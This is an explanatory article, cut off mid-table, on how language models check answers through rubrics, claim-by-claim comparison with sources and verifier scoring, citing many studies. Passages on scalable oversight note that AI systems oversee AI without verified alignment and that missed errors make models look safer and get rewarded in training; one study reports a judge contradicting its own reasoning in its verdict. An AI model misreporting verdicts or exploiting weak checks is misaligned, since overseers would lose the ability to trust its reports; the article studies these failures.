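# How language models check their own answers: separate criteria, claim-by-claim comparison with sources, and where self-checks fail

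## What it means for a model to check its own answer

In self-evaluation, a language model judges an answer that it wrote. The simplest version, a holistic check, gives one verdict on the whole answer. Structured self-evaluation divides the judgement into parts, gives each part a verdict and combines the verdicts. The parts can be criteria, which are qualities such as completeness, or claims, which are single statements that a checker can test one at a time. A list of criteria is called a rubric. Developers use these checks to catch errors before a user sees them, and to evaluate and train models.

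### A worked example

Suppose a user gives a model this notice from a local newspaper:

The Harlow Street library reopened in March after a $4 million renovation. The reading room now seats 120 people, up from 80. The library stays open until 9 p.m. on weekdays and is closed on Sundays.

The user asks what has changed at the library and when to visit. The model writes:

The Harlow Street library reopened in March after a $4 million renovation. Its reading room now seats 120 people, twice as many as before. The building stands beside the town hall.

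Two other facts are not in the notice. The newspaper got the cost of the renovation wrong, which was actually $6 million, and the library does stand beside the town hall.

In a structured check, the checker first needs to know what to judge. If it uses criteria, an obvious one is completeness, which the answer fails because the user asked when to visit and it gives no opening hours. If it judges claims, it has to split the answer's three sentences into five claims. Whole sentences can be too coarse to judge, since one sentence can be partly right and partly wrong, as the one about the reading room is.

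Next, the verifier (the model or program that gives the verdicts) searches the notice for evidence on each claim and decides whether that evidence supports the claim.

| Claim | Evidence in the notice | Verdict against the notice | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library reopened in March | "reopened in March" | Supported | Yes |
| The renovation cost $4 million | "cost $4 million" | Supported | No |
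| The reading room seats 120 | "now seats 120 people" | Supported | Yes |
| That is twice as many as before | "up from 80" | Contradicted | No |
| The building stands beside the town hall | None | Not supported | Yes |

The system then combines the verdicts. It can report the share of claims that are supported, here three in five, or apply a stricter rule and reject the answer if any claim fails. Finally, it accepts the answer, revises it or withholds it. A revision would change "twice as many" to "half as many again", drop the town hall and add the opening hours. It would leave the wrong cost in place, because a verifier that relies on the notice cannot detect that error.

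*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) checks summaries of academic papers claim by claim. One prompt splits the summary into claims, another judges each claim against the source, and an optional last prompt rewrites the summary using the criticisms. Splitting a text into claims shows which of them led to the verdict, though it does not always make the check more accurate.

### Supported, faithful, factual, truthful

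The last two columns of the table differ for the cost and the town hall, and most of the field's terms are meant to distinguish the two properties those columns record. A claim is *supported* if the source states it or if it follows directly from the source. "The reading room gained 40 seats" would count as supported, although the number 40 does not appear in the notice. An answer is *faithful* if the source supports every claim in it, and *factual* if its claims are true of the world, whatever the source contains. An answer that said only "The renovation cost $4 million" would be faithful but not factual, because the notice supports the claim but the claim is false. "The building stands beside the town hall" is true but not supported by the notice, so an answer containing only that claim would be factual but not faithful.

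Real systems also add true statements that the source doesn't contain. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year that the article never mentioned. They called such a true addition a "factual hallucination". In the systems of that time, these were mostly luck, and over 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong.

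The word "hallucination" itself is a source of trouble. George and Stuhlmüller apply it to any claim that the given source does not back, even if another source would. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation*, take the opposite view for systems that look up documents before answering. On their account a true statement from the model's own memory is no hallucination at all. They tie the two notions together in one formula for a claim *c*:

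P(*c* is true) = P(*c* is faithful) · P(*c* is true | faithful) + P(*c* is unfaithful) · P(*c* is true | unfaithful)

For the town hall claim, the probability of faithfulness is near zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how reliable the model's memory is. For the $4 million claim, that probability is near one, so the estimate depends on how much belief a claim deserves when the source supports it. Readers can therefore infer rather little about the detection rate under one definition of hallucination from the rate under the other.

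The line between supported and unsupported claims is also blurry. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary crediting him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The summary follows from the article only if the reader knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket. Ding and colleagues label such a sentence "Out-Dependent" because the document implies it only when combined with outside knowledge. Under the strict definition above, the sentence is unsupported. On average across models, about 9% of the summary sentences they collected were Out-Dependent, while GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6% of its sentences. Borderline cases are therefore at least as common as plain errors, and two careful annotators can score the same summary differently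 without either making a mistake. Support and truth can also differ in harder cases, where no document settles the matter.

An *untruthful* output is an answer that states or conveys something false, whatever the model intended. For example, "The library stays open until 9 p.m." is untruthful if it leads readers to believe the library is open that late on Sundays when it isn't. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes a truthful system, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which avoids asserting anything it does not believe. A model that trusted and repeated a mistaken library notice would be untruthful but not dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the truth. The definition of honesty as saying what one believes is disputed, and *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026)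 rejects it as too simple. The dispute matters less for checking claims, because a verdict of "supported" or "true" doesn't show what the model believed when it wrote the claim.

The best-known test of truthfulness is *TruthfulQA*, for which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions around common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. The test has become less useful, as current models approach the human level on the two-choice version that replaced the multiple-choice form in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) could also sort that version's true answers from its false ones 68.9% of the time without looking at the questions, using only six surface features such as negation and length.

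### Who checks, and with what in view

Descriptions of a model "checking itself" conflate at least three settings. In the first, the model judges its answer from memory, with no source to consult. Given only the library answer, it could find nothing odd about "twice as many as before". In the second, the same model judges the answer with the notice in view, so it can compare 120 with 80. In the third, a different model judges the answer, with or without the notice. If an experiment changes both the judge and what the judge can see, readers can't tell which change mattered.

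Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, changed only what the judge could see. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this careful, fluent reply found no fault with it in three separate runs. When the same judge could also see the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

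The pattern held on a large collection of human-labelled claims. Without the source, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 in balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Although the judges differed at least tenfold in price, the best one without the source did far worse than the worst one with it. The judges were assessing text that other systems had written, so the experiment isolates the effect of the source but doesn't test whether models judge their own text differently.

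Some evaluations give the judge the correct answer, not just a source. This makes the task much easier, and the results do not carry over to self-evaluation, where no answer key is available. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about solar-cell materials. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 99.4% of answers correctly with the key and 84.9% without it. Without the key, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers.

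The evidence is more mixed on whether it matters who wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared the gains from having models check their own solutions, those of a sibling model and those of an unrelated model. Self-checking brought little gain on any task, and checking an unrelated model's work often brought more. But *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a model behaves much the same whether it is judging its own fresh answer or acting as an outside judge. In both roles, seeing the reasoning behind the answer misled it. A check by the same model can still help. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a verifier with the same weights as the writer can look up a specific claim the writer never examined, though a blind spot they share will remain if neither examines it.

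*The Future of Facts* (2026) also distinguishes between a model verifying its own answers and a model verifying candidates that a user proposes. The share of wrong answers is the model's own error rate in self-evaluation, but depends on the user when the user supplies the candidates. That share strongly affects how a score looks.

### Reading the scores

Take a verifier that checks 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong.

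| | Verifier flags it | Verifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 12 (caught) | 8 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Correct claims | 8 (false alarms) | 72 (rightly passed) | 80 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right, here (12 + 72) / 100, or 84%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a verifier which passes everything unread would score 80%. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging the success rate on wrong claims and the success rate on correct ones:

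balanced accuracy = ½ · (12/20 + 72/80) = 75%

The verifier that passes everything gets ½ · (0 + 1), or 50%, which is what it deserves.

The two kinds of mistake need separate figures because their consequences differ. The verifier misses 8 of 20 errors, a rate of 40%, and raises false alarms on 8 of 80 correct claims, a rate of 10%. It raises 20 flags in total and 8 of them are mistaken, so a 10% false-alarm rate does not mean that 90% of the flags are right. If only 5 claims in 100 were wrong and both rates stayed the same, about three flags in four would be mistaken. George and Stuhlmüller found a similar pattern when they checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed every time the model passed a claim, but only 66% of the time when it flagged one.

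Many verifiers give a confidence score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cut-off. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer or claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the verifier in the table gives only two possible scores, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, 0.75. Fadeeva and colleagues used AUROC to test a model's estimates of the probability that its own claims were true. For a small Llama model writing long answers, the result was 0.573, little better than guessing, while the best version of their own method reached 0.653.

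Scores from different tests seldom match. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows how much a score depends on what the test counts as an error and on the unit it scores, which can be a whole answer, a claim or a stretch of words. The library answer counts as one failure if the unit is the answer and two if the unit is the claim. If the test scores truth instead of support, two claims still fail, but one of them is the $4 million cost instead of the town hall.

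### Why models do the checking

People cannot read everything that models write, let alone verify it. Kumar and colleagues note that each human-labelled collection they used took substantial expert effort to cover a few thousand outputs, a number that a deployed system can produce in seconds. The need for expertise also limits how much people can check. When George and Stuhlmüller hired non-expert contractors to judge claims about academic papers, the contractors agreed with one another on only 38% of the unsupported ones.

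"Scalable oversight" is AI safety researchers' term for the general problem of accurately supervising models whose work people can no longer check efficiently. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. A person or an automated system has to check whether those answers are right before they can be used as training data.

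In practice, the verifier is increasingly another model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, leading developers now use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations, and nobody has yet verified that the overseeing models are aligned. When a verifier misses errors, an evaluation makes the model look safer than it is, and training rewards the model for making those errors.

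## Listing criteria and scoring each one

In a check by criteria, a model writes a rubric for the question before a judge reads the answer. The judge, which may be the same model, then scores the answer on each criterion. For the library question, the rubric might cover accuracy, whether the answer deals with both the changes and the opening hours, and how easy it is to read. Without a rubric, the judge applies its own criteria, which readers can't see.

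### Writing the rubric

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, print full prompts for both steps. In outline, the instructions are:

1. List what the question asks for outright and what it requires without saying so. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for example, has to avoid jargon.
2. Write two to five criteria. Each should test one quality and rest on the question alone, not on any particular answer.
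3. Give each criterion a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Describe what earns 1.0 and what earns 0.0 on each criterion, with levels in between where they help.
5. Score the answer on every criterion, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.

The rubric writer gets the first four instructions and the judge gets the fifth. For each criterion, the rubric writer returns a one-sentence description, a weight and scoring levels. The judge returns its reasoning and a total. In the prompt's example, about explaining photosynthesis, one criterion with a weight of 0.25 covers the four substances that photosynthesis uses and produces. An answer scores 1.0 on this criterion for naming all four correctly and 0.6 for naming three.

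### From separate scores to one number

The usual total is a weighted sum. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the answer scores *sᵢ* on it, then

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

An answer that scores 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0 on criteria weighted 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 gets 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.86.

A checklist uses yes-or-no items instead of graded levels. If the answer meets *C* of *T* items, its score is C/T, so every item counts equally, however important it is. Judges seem to handle yes-or-no items better than graded ones. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement with people was measured by macro F1, which averages performance over the possible verdicts. It was 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no scoring and 0.53 to 0.57 on a three-level scale. Part of that gap arises because a guess between two options is right more often than a guess among three.

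Both formulas let good marks on minor qualities make up for failure on the main one. Suppose a user who is free only on Sunday asks whether the library is open then and what the renovation changed. According to the library's notice, it is closed on Sundays. A fluent answer says the library is open until 9 p.m. on Sunday, then describes the renovation correctly and clearly. A terse answer reads "Closed Sundays. More seats."

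| Criterion | Weight | Fluent answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Organisation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.70** | **0.65** |
| **With a veto on accuracy** | | **0** | **0.65** |

The fluent answer scores higher, although it would send the user to a place that is closed. A more lenient judge might give it 0.5 for accuracy because the rest of it is right, which would raise its total to 0.85. On a ten-item checklist with one item about Sundays, it could score 9/10.

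A veto sets the total to zero if the accuracy score falls below a cut-off, here 0.5, and otherwise leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Li and colleagues get a similar effect from a "dealbreaker" criterion with a weight of about 0.8, which would limit the fluent answer's score to 0.2. Their prompt restricts this criterion to questions with short, checkable answers, so the problem in the table remains for long explanations.

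A veto also depends entirely on the accuracy score. If the judge has not seen the notice and gives the fluent answer 1.0 for accuracy, the total is 1.0 and the veto does not apply. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that more answers pass when a pass mark is applied to judges' scores than when the same mark is applied to the correct scores.

### From fixed criteria to trained rubrics

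In 2023, G-Eval gave a model the criteria for a task and a list of evaluation steps, and its developers reported closer agreement with human ratings of news summaries. That advantage may not have lasted. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reran the G-Eval prompts on five recent models, without the original's probability weighting, and compared them with the plain guidelines for human annotators. Agreement with experts was 0.506 for the G-Eval prompts and 0.501 for the plain guidelines, measured by Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings; 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

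A later method, branch-solve-merge (2024), had the model itself split the evaluation into sub-tasks (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, 2026). InfoBench (2024) turned each instruction into yes-or-no questions, and CheckEval (2025) reported that such checklists raised agreement.

EvoLM, the system that Li and colleagues built, uses rubrics as a training signal. One model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, writes both the rubrics and the answers, and a smaller model that never changes, Qwen3-1.7B, does the scoring. Training alternates between the two roles every 50 steps. In one phase, answers with higher rubric scores become more likely. In the other, the rubric writer earns a reward for criteria that separate a better answer *a⁺* from a worse one *a⁻*:

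reward = 0.7 · (S(a⁺) − S(a⁻)) + 0.3 · F

Here *F* is 1 if the rubric follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. The pairs are labeled automatically. The "better" answer is the model's current one, and the "worse" one comes from 20 to 100 training steps earlier, on the assumption that training has improved the model since.

The model trained with EvoLM's rubrics averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics and 66.7% when GPT-4.1 did. This modest gain doesn't establish that the rubrics are accurate. Li and colleagues also tested whether rankings based on EvoLM's rubrics matched rankings based on rubrics that medical experts had written. They matched on 58.4% of pairs, and rankings based on GPT-4.1's rubrics matched on 52.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. A scoring method can also be better at picking preferred answers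 but less useful for training. On one benchmark, a conventional reward model, which outputs a number without any criteria, picked the preferred answer 86.4% of the time, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics. Yet training on the reward model's scores produced the weakest model, at 59.7%.

MARCA, a test of web search in English and Portuguese by Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026), has 52 questions, each with its own checklist written by people. A request for a report on the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes comes with 14 items, one of which requires the answer to name Brady Corbet as best director. For facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count, a program fetches the current value at scoring time. GPT-4.1, which is given the expected answers, marks each item as met or not met and adds a short explanation. The score is the fraction of items met, so it measures how much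 of the required information a model found. Almeida and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each question, and average scores ranged from 0.260 to about 0.90.

### Separate scores against one overall score

Huynh and colleagues tested whether scoring criteria separately makes a judge model agree more closely with human ratings. They used 50 InfoBench instructions with five answers each. Three experts had rated the answers both overall and item by item. The judge gave one overall score, answered all the yes-or-no items in a single call, or answered each item in a separate call. The table gives Kendall's τ for GPT-4o.

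| What the judge did | Against experts' scores of the same kind | Against experts' overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| One call per item | 0.464 | 0.474 |
| All items in one call | 0.167 | 0.34 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the human target stays the same. The overall score does better in both columns, and Llama 3.1 70B showed the same order. Huynh and colleagues offer two explanations. The judge's answers drifted towards "yes" when it answered all the items together, and the share of "yes" answers ignores that some items matter more to people than others.

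Scoring criteria separately gave mixed results on student essays. For an argumentative task with complicated overall instructions, four of the five separately scored criteria agreed with people better than the overall score did. For a simpler task, all four criteria agreed with people less well than the overall score did. Separate scoring may therefore help most where the overall judgement is hard to make, though three essay tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

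Showing the judge a list of criteria seems to do little on its own. Han and Kim rewrote annotation guidelines as lists of sub-criteria but still asked for one score per quality. Agreement with experts on news summaries went from 0.501 to 0.480, a difference within the margin of error, and didn't change on medical conversations or general dialogue. They also had a model reword the sub-criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On the summaries, this increased agreement among the judges but not their agreement with the experts.

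*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared one call per criterion with one call for the whole rubric on 5,003 judgements with human labels. The choice did not change the paper's main conclusions, but those concern how language models compare with cheaper classifiers, so this is only indirect evidence that the two arrangements are equally accurate. A more worrying result is that judges share errors. When a classifier called Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the rubrics did not mention. Even so, a second judge using the same rubric adds less protection than it appears to.

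Consistency across repeated checks is separate from agreement with people. When Han and Kim ran the same check on the summaries three times, GPT-6 Luna's scores differed between two runs 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the rubric's criteria listed and partly reworded, three of the five judges became more consistent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 became less consistent.

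Stable scores can still be wrong. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score essays repeatedly and found that one or two runs were enough for a reproducible score, but averaging more runs did not bring the scores up to human accuracy. The models' average marks for the same essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, so a pass mark that suits one judge may be far too strict for another.

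### When one impression colours every score

Separate scores are useful only if they measure separate things. A judge may rate an answer as more accurate because of its style, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a similar pattern in 12,000 GPT-4o judgements, where scores for correctness, completeness and style largely followed a single underlying factor. This doesn't prove that one score influenced another, since good answers may be good in several ways at once.

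Sunkavalli tried to remove this ambiguity using 977 Portuguese essays with five official criteria. A statistical model was used to account for essay quality and the judge's severity, and to estimate how strongly the judge's five scores were still correlated. When judges gave all five scores in one call, this leftover correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Six of the cheaper models then scored each criterion in a separate call. Their median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This is the best evidence for separate calls, although a lower leftover correlation does not guarantee more accurate scores.

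Human raters' scores also show leakage between criteria. Models and trained raters scored the same traits on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the models' median leakage was 0.19, and the human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the models' median was 0.37, and the human raters' figures were 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study, across different essay sets, had suggested that models show more leakage than people, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two recent judges separated four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did, but grouped those qualities differently. A judge's scores can therefore be distinct from one another without measuring the same qualities as the experts' scores.

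### Criteria missing from the list

A rubric can't catch a fault that none of its criteria cover. An answer to the Golden Globes question could name every winner, give the wrong date for the ceremony and still score 14/14 on a checklist that covers only the winners. Such gaps are more likely when a model writes the rubric for its own answer, because a model that forgot the opening hours in the library answer may forget them again in the rubric. The same limit applies to the reports in which OpenAI's models list a task's objectives before checking them.

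Judge models do not reliably make up for missing criteria. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that removing the criteria from the prompt lowered agreement with people more than removing the reference answer did. Splitting the answer into claims would catch the wrong date but not the missing opening hours, because the list would then come from what the answer contains.

### Criteria the judge has no means to assess

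An "accuracy" criterion in a rubric names what the judge should check but doesn't supply the facts to check against. The EvoLM prompt advises against weighting accuracy heavily for long answers because the criterion is too general for the judge to assess. Training made the model's criteria more specific. Asked for a rubric on the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote criteria such as whether the answer "correctly calculates the maximum area", while the trained model put 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144. Across 100 test questions, the share of criteria containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

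A very small judge model can check an answer for the number 144. But the rubric writer has to work that number out first, and in EvoLM the same model also writes the answers. If it arrived at 140 both times, the judge would reward the mistake. Li and colleagues found a hint of this bias. The judge picked the preferred answer somewhat more often when using rubrics from a separate model (48.4% against 46.0%), although the models trained on the two kinds of rubric performed equally well.

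How well judges do also depends on which quality they are scoring. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that judges agreed with people 78–84% of the time on whether a research plan met its requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge matched human annotators on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no items. Judging is harder when it requires specialist knowledge. According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges that checked diagnosis codes confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and so overstated how well the models had done.

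Sometimes the judge has the information it needs and still returns the wrong verdict. Han and Kim tested a criterion that fails any response asking the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had done this and should fail, then marked the criterion as met.

Having something to compare an answer with helps a model judge it. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested whether judges follow the meaning of a rating scale or habitual assumptions about which end of the scale is better. On news summaries, six of seven judges were most reliable on consistency, which they can check against the article, and least reliable on coherence or relevance. The judges in Kumar and colleagues' study also did much better when they could see the source.

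## Splitting an answer into claims and matching them to the source

Most claim-by-claim checks derive from FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023. A model breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A person or a second model then marks each fact as supported or unsupported by a chosen source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the percentage supported. In the paper's first example, reproduced in O'Connor's lecture slides *Factuality* (2025), two models write a biography of the actress Bridget Moynahan. One biography scores 66.7% and the other 10.0%, but a method that gives one verdict per text would fail both. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

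Much of the later work has focused on the splitting step. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), VeriScore (2024) extracts only statements that evidence could confirm or refute, and Molecular Facts (2024) keeps claims short but understandable on their own. Claimify (2025) selects sentences, resolves their ambiguities and extracts claims in separate stages. The paper's own method, Distill and Align, combines similar steps in a single prompt.

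### From one sentence to five claims

Suppose an answer about the Harlow Street library contains this sentence:

It reopened in March after a $4 million renovation, now seats 120 people in a charming reading room, and stays open until 9 p.m. every day.

The Distill and Align prompt gives the model this sentence, the user's question and up to two sentences on either side. The model then works through four steps:

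1. Keep what evidence can settle. "Charming" is an opinion, so the model drops it. The prompt also excludes advice, unattributed speculation and remarks that little is known about something. It keeps attributed opinions, so "critics called the room charming" would stay in, but only as a claim about what critics said.
2. Rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone. "It" becomes "the Harlow Street library". The model may use only the question and the neighbouring sentences for this, not its own knowledge.
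3. Note how the facts relate to each other. Here, the reopening came after the renovation.
4. Split the sentence into the smallest claims that preserve those relations.

The verifier then compares each claim with the library's notice.

| Claim | Relevant words in the notice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Harlow Street library reopened in March | "reopened in March" | Supported |
| The Harlow Street library reopened after a renovation | "reopened in March after a $4 million renovation" | Supported |
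| The renovation of the Harlow Street library cost $4 million | "a $4 million renovation" | Supported |
| The reading room of the Harlow Street library seats 120 people | "now seats 120 people" | Supported |
| The Harlow Street library stays open until 9 p.m. every day | "until 9 p.m. on weekdays and is closed on Sundays" | Contradicted |

Many systems have only two labels and would mark the last claim "not supported", the same label they give to a claim the source never mentions.

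The order of the steps varies. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) first split the answer into claims, then had a model label each claim as objective or subjective, and evaluated only the objective ones.

The notice is short enough for the verifier to read in full. With a large source, a search program first has to find the relevant passages, using the claim as its query. Magomere and colleagues retrieved five Wikipedia passages per claim, or ten Google results. The need to search is the main practical reason for rewriting claims to stand alone, because a search for "it stays open until 9 p.m." could return passages about almost any library. Each extra claim also requires another search and another call to the verifier.

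Retrieved passages can be related to a claim without showing whether it is true. One answer called the baseball pitcher Eric Hacker a free agent "as of March 2023". The search found passages that described him as a free agent in earlier periods, and the verifier accepted the claim. Splitting the claim further would not have helped, since it was already about as small as it could be.

### Getting a verdict on each claim

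A verdict is easiest to read when the model writes out its comparison of the claim and the passage, then ends with "yes" or "no". A person can inspect the reasoning, but the final answer doesn't always follow from it, as Han and Kim found with Claude Haiku 4.5.

A developer can also skip the reasoning and read the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its first word. These give a score between 0 and 1:

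s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. With the common cut-off of 0.5, the claim counts as supported. This method works only if the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

The third option is a small classifier trained only to judge whether a passage supports a statement. MiniCheck, for example, has 770 million parameters and learned from examples that GPT-4 generated. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) tested all these types except written reasoning on about 3,100 human-labelled pieces of model-written text, with half kept for the final test. The table gives balanced accuracy.

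| Verifier | Form of the verdict | News summaries | Biographies | Search-engine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Yes" or "No" | 75.7% | 82.4% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Probability of "Yes" | 72.3% | 75.2% | 71.6% |
| MiniCheck | Trained classifier | 70.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| TrueTeacher | Trained classifier | 68.9% | 71.7% | 57.8% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rows differ in both model and form of verdict, so the table can't show which methods are better. It does show that a specialised classifier can compete with a general model about 35 times its size.

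TrueTeacher ranked supported claims above unsupported ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.805, but the fixed cut-off of 0.5 brought its score on the same claims down to 57.8%, close to guessing. Choosing a better cut-off requires some labelled examples. Bouchard and colleagues studied how well cut-offs transfer, using scores based on how consistently a model repeats a claim across several answers. When they applied a claim-level cut-off to a new dataset but kept the scoring method, F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by at most 0.028. Some cut-offs failed badly when the scoring method changed, so a developer who replaces the verifier should probably set the cut-off again.

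### How large a claim should be

FActScore's "atomic" facts can still contain more than one thing to check. Cattan and colleagues discuss a news summary stating that a man died of measles. According to the source, he had measles and had died, but tests had not yet established the cause. The summary's claim is unsupported as a whole, even though the source supports the part about his death.

QASemConsistency cuts the text into question-and-answer pairs, each linking one event to one participant or circumstance, such as who acted, when or why. The source supports "Who died? A man" but not "How someone died? From measles." For the full summary, FActScore's instructions produced five claims, one of them supported, for a score of 20%. QASemConsistency produced twelve smaller units, seven supported, for 58%. The summary and its errors were the same both times, so a percentage of supported claims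 means little unless readers know how large the claims are.

Cattan and colleagues' method averaged 6.3 pairs per sentence across their data, compared with 4.1 claims for FActScore. For 27% of the events, some pairs were supported and others weren't, an error that a larger claim hides. It is less clear that the smaller units give a better overall score. On 16 pairs of biographies, scores based on the smaller units had a correlation of 0.71 with people's preferences, compared with 0.67 for FActScore, but there were too few examples for that difference to mean anything.

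The question-and-answer pairs also need the summary for context. "How someone died?" makes sense beside the summary but would be useless as a search query, so the method suits cases where the verifier can read the whole source. The unusual format did not seem to reduce the verifiers' accuracy. When Cattan and colleagues converted the pairs into ordinary statements, the balanced accuracy of one verifier, Gemma 2 9B, fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points, though mistakes by the much smaller model that did the converting may account for some of the drop.

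Verifiers do not all do best with the smallest claims. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured the size of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

so that one fact has an atomicity of 0, two facts 1 and four facts 2. They built claims of known size by merging single facts in pairs, then measured how sure each verifier was:

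confidence = |P(True) − P(False)|

When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was given retrieved passages, its confidence was highest for claims containing one fact. Confidence was highest at two facts per claim for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and at four for a T5 model trained for fact-checking. Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy in these tests (0.88).

Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the size, an approach they call dynamic decomposition. For each claim, the network decides whether to have a language model split it in two or to leave it alone. The reward for a split is

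reward = average confidence in the pieces − confidence in the original claim

The splitting model and the verifier themselves don't change. The results depended on whose text the system checked. For claims of two or four facts from the search engine Perplexity, accuracy was 0.12 higher on average than with other splitting methods. For four-fact claims from ChatGPT, the verifier's confidence rose, but accuracy was lower than with any of the four alternatives. With retrieved passages, accuracy was 0.652, compared with 0.809 to 0.887 for the alternatives. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a verifier too weak for ChatGPT's more complicated claims. The alternatives' scores may also overstate how well they worked. In one setting, all four scored exactly 0.835, as they would if the verifier had rejected every claim in a set where 83.5% were false. Either way, training a system to split claims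 in ways that raise a verifier's confidence can lower the verifier's accuracy.

Distill and Align trains the splitter itself. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first imitates about 13,700 examples from a much larger one. It then practises with a reward that has three equally weighted parts, one of which is for correct formatting. Another is for helping the verifier reach the right verdict on the original sentence:

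verifier reward = 1 − (p − ℓ)²

Here *ℓ* is 1 if people labelled the sentence as supported and 0 if they didn't, and *p* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the sentence's claims. The last part comes from a judge model that scores each claim against a checklist. The weights are 0.40 for whether someone could find the right evidence using the claim alone, 0.30 for explicit names and references, and 0.15 each for necessary qualifiers and the absence of additions.

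Magomere and colleagues compared this splitter with earlier ones across six test settings. The table gives the average number of claims per text and the macro-F1.

| Splitter | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.51% |
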